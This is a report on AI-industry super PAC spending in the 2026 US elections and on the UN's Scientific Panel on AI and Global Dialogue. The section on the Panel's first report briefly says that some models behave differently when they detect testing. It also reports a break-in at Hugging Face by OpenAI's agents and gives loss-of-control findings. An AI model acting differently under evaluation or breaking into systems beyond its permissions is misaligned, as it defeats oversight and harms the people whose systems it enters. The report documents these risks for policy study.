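The group launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first four states.

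Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to help friendly candidates of both parties and punish hostile ones. Andreessen Horowitz had funded Fairshake, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two chief strategists, had advised it. A fund of this kind can influence politicians without spending much in their own races, because a legislator who has seen it end a colleague's career may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk.

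Leading the Future has affiliated super PACs for Republican races (American Mission) and Democratic ones (Think Big). Building the Future, which promotes data centres, joined them late in the 2026 campaign. The network also includes an advocacy group, Build American AI, which campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics, lists American Mission as having raised $250,000 and spent $16.3 million, so nearly all its money must have come from elsewhere in the network.

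The network wanted light regulation and a single national framework that would override state AI laws. Its other chief strategist, Zac Moffatt, argued that the country needed one set of rules, and the candidates it backed opposed a "patchwork" of state ones. The argument has some merit, since a company selling the same model nationwide would otherwise have to satisfy many legislatures. Opponents replied that Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state laws, so overriding them would leave companies with fewer rules. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote that August that the aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation".

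On 26 August Meta announced its own super PAC for California state elections and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Two days later Colorado postponed its law on discrimination by AI systems from February to June 2026.

### What the network raised

Published totals for Leading the Future differ because they include different kinds of money. The "more than $100 million" at launch was commitments. The network said its super PACs and advocacy groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Federal election filings showed only $50.8 million for the super PAC and its affiliated groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Part of the gap is probably money for advocacy groups, which the filings leave out, and part may be pledges donors had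 not yet paid. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by January 2026 and $25 million by November.

The network then reported no donations for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted donating at all.

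The network also faced a well-funded rival, Public First, which launched a few months after Leading the Future. Public First supports stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections. Although Anthropic's donation cannot fund campaigning, it may free other donors' money for that purpose.

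### The Bores race and the primary record

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for developers of the most advanced models. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's combined total was slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

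Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future's money may have contributed to the defeat of Bores, who had helped write a state AI law. The result may have discouraged other legislators from regulating AI, but it also gave Bores's cause a lot of publicity.

Elsewhere the industry's record in primaries looks strong. The network claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. In *Election results*, the journalist Molly White found that crypto and AI super PACs achieved their goal in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money in the primaries, or 91%. By dollars spent, the success rate was only 72%, which suggests that they did worse in the most expensive contests.

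A high win rate says little about what the money achieved, because a super PAC chooses its own races. Suppose one backs 90 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who have an even chance, and suppose its advertisements change nobody's vote. It can still expect this many wins out of 100:

0.95 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 90.5

Showing that the money worked would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Close races are a better guide than safe ones, though. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners can still earn a group goodwill and access in Congress, even if it doesn't change who gets elected.

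### November 2026

White counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 House and Senate seats, over the whole campaign. Most of it went to primaries. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

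The only competitive race on which it spent heavily was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans whom either network had backed also lost, and Bores, the candidate on whom Public First spent the most, had not reached the general election.

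The defeats need the same caution as the primary wins. Democrats won a sweeping victory nationwide, including in states that Republicans normally hold, and Graham might well have lost without any AI money. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. But when data centres were on the ballot, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 state and local measures.

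The setback may hurt the network most by making it less able to intimidate lawmakers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less, and to pass a strong AI law early in 2027 that overrode fewer state rules than the industry wanted. Such a law would still need Trump's signature. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

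## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), in which 40 experts assess research on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither can make rules. The panel is meant to give all 193 member states a shared set of facts, and the dialogue is meant to give them a place to discuss those facts. Most of these states have little say in AI governance elsewhere. A UN count found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, took no part in the major discussions of it.

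### What governments fought over

Governments had promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. Negotiating the details took most of a year. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, issued a first full draft in March 2025 and revised it five times between May and August. The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The changes made to it since the June drafts show where governments disagreed.

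| Issue | Draft of 4 June | Draft of 24 June | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | disclosure encouraged | disclosure required | disclosure required |
| Cap on similar members | none | two per nationality | two per nationality or affiliation |
| Military AI | no explicit limit on the two bodies | outside the resolution's scope | outside the resolution and both bodies' activities |
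| Political result | a chapter on AI in a later review of the Compact | a new resolution on AI governance | consultations on "common understandings" |

One dispute was about how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Under the May draft, a committee of 20, half of them nominated by governments, would have chosen the members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June dropped the committee and had the Secretary-General propose a list instead. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to play a larger part in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to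 protect the Panel from big technology companies, which may explain why the rules on conflicts of interest grew stricter.

The other big dispute was over what the Dialogue should lead to. The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June provided for a further resolution on AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reported that this proved contentious, and the July draft replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration. The final text offers governments that wanted the UN to move towards common rules on AI only consultations, which feed into a review of the whole Compact.

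The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The UN General Assembly record shows that the Assembly's president submitted the draft. The Global Solutions Initiative's commentary *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* wrongly credits the United States with sponsoring it alongside 123 co-sponsors. The commentary probably confused it with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States did sponsor.

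However, the United States let the 2025 AI resolution pass when it could have demanded a vote and opposed it. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### How the Panel works

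The resolution sets out the appointment of members in four steps:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality.
2. The Secretary-General picks 40 names, weighing expertise, range of disciplines, region and gender. Governments' nominees get "due consideration" but no guaranteed places. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
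3. The General Assembly appoints the members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments.
4. The members elect two co-chairs, one each from the developed and the developing world, and can add as many as three vice-chairs.

The Panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. It summarises existing research rather than doing its own. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can show that a safeguard often fails but cannot tell governments to require a better one. It presents each report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

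The Panel cannot cover military AI, so its first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. This is a large gap in what is supposed to be a global assessment, because civilian and military risks often come from the same models.

Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

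The United States had turned against the project by the time the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. It demanded a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and argued that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The resolution gives neither body any power to regulate, so the complaint about regulation makes more sense as a worry about where the talks might lead, given the June draft's plan for a further resolution.

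### Who approves the text

The obvious model for the Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

The International AI Safety Report is newer and is produced differently. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was its interim version. Bengio leads it too. He and the other writers decide its content, and experts nominated by about 30 governments comment on drafts but cannot veto them.

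The UN Panel is closer to the AI Safety Report on this point. No government approves the Panel's text, and the Panel says in its first report that it had full discretion over the content (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

None of the three binds governments to do anything. Line-by-line approval still carries political weight, because a government that has accepted a climate summary cannot easily dispute it afterwards. Governments can ignore the UN Panel more easily, but the Panel works faster, and produced its first report within about four months of its first meeting. That is probably the better trade-off for a subject that changes as fast as AI, since an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that nobody used any more.

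### The first report

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share, and some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The Panel also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

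Governments therefore have to either act on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk missing their chance, which the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". The Panel cannot do much about this because it can only summarise published research. Its briefs help a little, because it can issue them between annual reports. The first came out on 21 September 2026 and dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents.

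Much of the report is about how unevenly AI is distributed. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. AI serves most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages poorly or not at all. In Tigrinya, which at least seven million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

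The Panel declined to draw a conclusion about jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The Panel took the difference as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

The report only just kept to the ban on prescriptions. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and mentions that a proposed global fund for AI may help poorer countries. Most readers would take those as mild recommendations.

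### Independence and money

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. They pointed out that the report contains no declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database.

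This matters because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, by Oweke's count. The cap on nationality does little about this, as a French or Indian researcher can work for an American company. The cap on affiliation stops any one company from having more than two members, but it does not limit the industry's total. Members have pledged to take no instructions from governments or anyone else, and a panel without anyone from the companies that build the most advanced models would know less about those models. That knowledge is a good reason to include such members, but it does not justify keeping their interests private.

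Some governments worried about influence from other governments. Ukraine abstained in February because it had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted for the list but urged members to publish rules on how they would weigh evidence and settle disagreements. The resolution contains no such rules because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on them and settled for a vague text.

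Tucker and colleagues made two further criticisms of the report itself:

- **Disagreement:** the Panel is supposed to record where scientists disagree, but its report presents a "broad consensus" of members. This is partly fair. The report lists questions that research has not settled, such as the effect of AI on productivity, but it never shows where the members themselves differed.
- **Priorities:** they thought the report gave too much space to advanced AI and catastrophe, and too little to inequality and the harm that existing systems do. This is less convincing, since half of the report's eight headline findings concern concentration, unequal access or the conditions that countries need to benefit from AI.

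Funding is a practical problem because the Secretary-General must support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources". The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The UN was already cutting staff when it took on this work. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) warned that the UN's digital office had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding.

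The Panel's donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by the founder of eBay. The resolution requires contributions to be public, but the Panel has named its donors without disclosing the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of capture. They proposed pooling contributions so that no donor could be linked to a particular piece of work.

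They also wanted to separate the Panel from the digital office, which has its own policy aims. The office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, although according to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give it that job and wanted to draw on agencies across the UN. Several other agencies did supply staff, and the Panel says that the staff who help draft its reports answer to the Panel on content.

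### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and takes place alongside another UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attend. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the topics and write a summary, which is not negotiated line by line and is not binding.

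The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just after the Panel's report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

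Consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. In them, governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they lack. Most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The two aims can support each other, since a country without technical staff cannot check whether a model is safe. But they compete for money and for time at the two-day meeting.

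The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement found by the co-chairs: AI holds promise but has wide-ranging effects; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Hardly anyone would object to these points, so they show little about whether governments can agree on anything difficult. Among experts who discussed the meeting later in July, several saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract and could not see what would come next.

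Sceptics also ask whether the world needs another forum. The G7, the OECD, a series of AI summits and standards bodies already discuss AI, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The Panel answers that other efforts are partial or temporary, while the UN includes every country. That argument is stronger for the Dialogue than for the Panel, whose report covers many of the same topics as the International AI Safety Report. The experts took some encouragement from the overlap in the risks that the two reports identify, but the overlap is less reassuring because Bengio leads both.

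The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel will present its next annual report there, and the co-chairs will hold the consultations on "common understandings" that replaced the planned resolution. The Dialogue's future after that is unclear because the resolution calls for a meeting every year but names places only for 2026 and 2027. Some of the experts took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for just one more meeting. During its session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies. The Panel's members will have more than a year left in their terms when that session opens.
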